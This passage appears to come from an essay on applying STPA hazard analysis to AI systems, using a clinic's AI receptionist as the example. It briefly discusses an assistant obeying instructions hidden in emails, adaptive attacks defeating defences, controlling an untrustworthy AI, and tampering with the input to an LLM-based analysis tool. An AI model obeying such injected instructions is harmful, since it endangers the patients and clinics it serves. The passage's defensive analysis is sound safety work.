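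Studies that apply these methods to AI are mostly worked examples. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument about controlling an untrustworthy AI. He concluded that STPA can identify causes of hazards that unstructured analysis may miss, and recommended using it alongside capability tests. He compared STPA only with less systematic analysis, so the study doesn't show what it adds to a good set of tests.

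Rismani and colleagues give a clearer example from the sepsis warning. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted a wrong alarm or misunderstood a correct one. The argument is sound, but they didn't test it by running an audit to see what it would miss, and a good audit might include a study of doctors.

A proper comparison could give a team of testers and a team of STPA analysts the same budget and the same assistant, after a third team had planted faults in the assistant's model, tools, staff instructions and contract. The mix of faults would largely determine the winner. The testers would be bound to lose if half the faults were in the contract, and the analysts would do badly if all of them were unusual phrasings that fool the model. The mix should therefore come from records of real incidents. Those records might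 still favour STPA, because most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues reconstructed involved ordinary hazards rather than attackers, and public records leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

STPA can show that the assistant might obey an instruction hidden in an email, but not whether it does so once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Nobody could have worked out from a diagram that adaptive attacks would defeat most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. The clinic needs STPA to decide which failures to test for, and then has to run those tests to find out how likely the failures are.

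### Cost and dependence on the analyst

Published accounts rarely say how many hours an analysis took, but Rismani and colleagues do describe the work behind their three studies. For the sepsis warning, the lead author met the developer and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin pump, she met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The three studies produced nine control diagrams. A small clinic can't do this for each program it buys, and Rismani and colleagues accept that a lack of money and staff could keep the method from spreading.

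The vendor could do most of the analysis once and share it with the clinics. The shared analysis would cover the assistant, its tools and a receptionist's typical duties, and each clinic would check only what differs, such as whether anyone has time to phone patients. This is cheaper, but the vendor is unlikely to list its own contract as a hazard. A professional association of clinics, or an insurer with many clinics as customers, would be better suited to write that part.

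Language models may also reduce the cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which a model carries out STPA, then applies STPA to the tool itself. It reports several ways the tool could mislead people. For example, the tool might email a report while errors remained unresolved, or attribute two parts of the same analysis to different versions of the model. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system. A criminal who got into the clinic's files might delete the sentence about contact details, and the tool would then omit the attack route he planned to use.

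The analyst's judgement also affects the result. The analyst decides what counts as a loss and where to draw the boundary. Rismani and colleagues concede that a careless analyst can leave out the social causes that the method is good at finding. They suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists.

The overlap between two analysts' lists of hazards gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in a second. If one analyst finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *c* are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. For example, if they find 20 and 15 hazards, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain.

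This estimate assumes that a hazard found by one analyst is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both trained as engineers, they will probably find the same technical hazards and overlook the same social ones, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. Pairing an engineer with a receptionist from another clinic would give a better estimate, and probably a better analysis.

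A careful analysis can still become a formality. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss "paper safety", a criticism of safety cases that only confirm a decision someone has already made. They argue that the analysis should start when development does and continue until the system is retired, so that it can change the design. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests. For the clinic, this means doing the analysis before signing the contract, while the clinic can still ask for notice of new tools, and updating the analysis whenever the vendor adds one.

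### No comparable score

A customer can compare two models by their attack success rates, though that measure is imperfect. STPA produces a list of hazards, and the number of hazards is a poor measure of security. A clinic with 30 listed hazards may be less secure than one with 12, or it may have had a better analyst. Comparing the percentage of requirements that each clinic has met doesn't help either, because an analyst can raise it by writing easy requirements.

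This is a serious disadvantage for anyone choosing between products, and it partly explains why companies and regulators prefer tests. A trade body could reduce it by specifying a few losses that every clinic must consider and a standard test for each. For example, every clinic might send a forged request for a new address each month and report how often it succeeded. Clinics could then be compared on that one loss, but they would still need the full analysis to find hazards specific to each clinic.

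Some people who use these methods may not want a single score. The conflict over the therapy notes, for example, has no correct value, and averaging the patient's and the insurer's satisfaction would hide what each of them cares about.

### Participation without power

Organisations can also use participation to gain approval for decisions they have already made. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Delgado and others which found that such exercises tend to consult users or advocacy groups without giving them any more power over decisions. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation, often for little or no pay, can become exploitative. The company gets their expertise and may also get to say it consulted the community.

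Multilateral analysis is open to the same abuse. The clinic's insurer pays for many of the treatments and can threaten to reject claims, while a patient can only threaten to go to another clinic, if there is one nearby. A negotiation between them will probably favour the insurer, however carefully somebody fills in the conflict table. Some affected people, such as future patients, can't take part.

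The choice is often between weak participation and none. Patients at a meeting might mention that several of them share an email account with a spouse. No engineer at the vendor would know this, and it could change the threat model. The clinic benefits from this information even if it ignores everything else the patients say, so it has reason to pay them for it and reason not to treat their attendance as consent.

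The clinic could easily give patients some real power by agreeing in advance that the assistant will not send therapy notes to anyone unless a patients' panel has approved the procedure, and that the panel can withdraw its approval after a leak. The panel would decide only this matter, and the clinic and the insurer would have to persuade it. A vendor that serves 1,000 clinics would find this promise harder to make, because its assistant would have to follow every panel's decision, and those decisions might differ.
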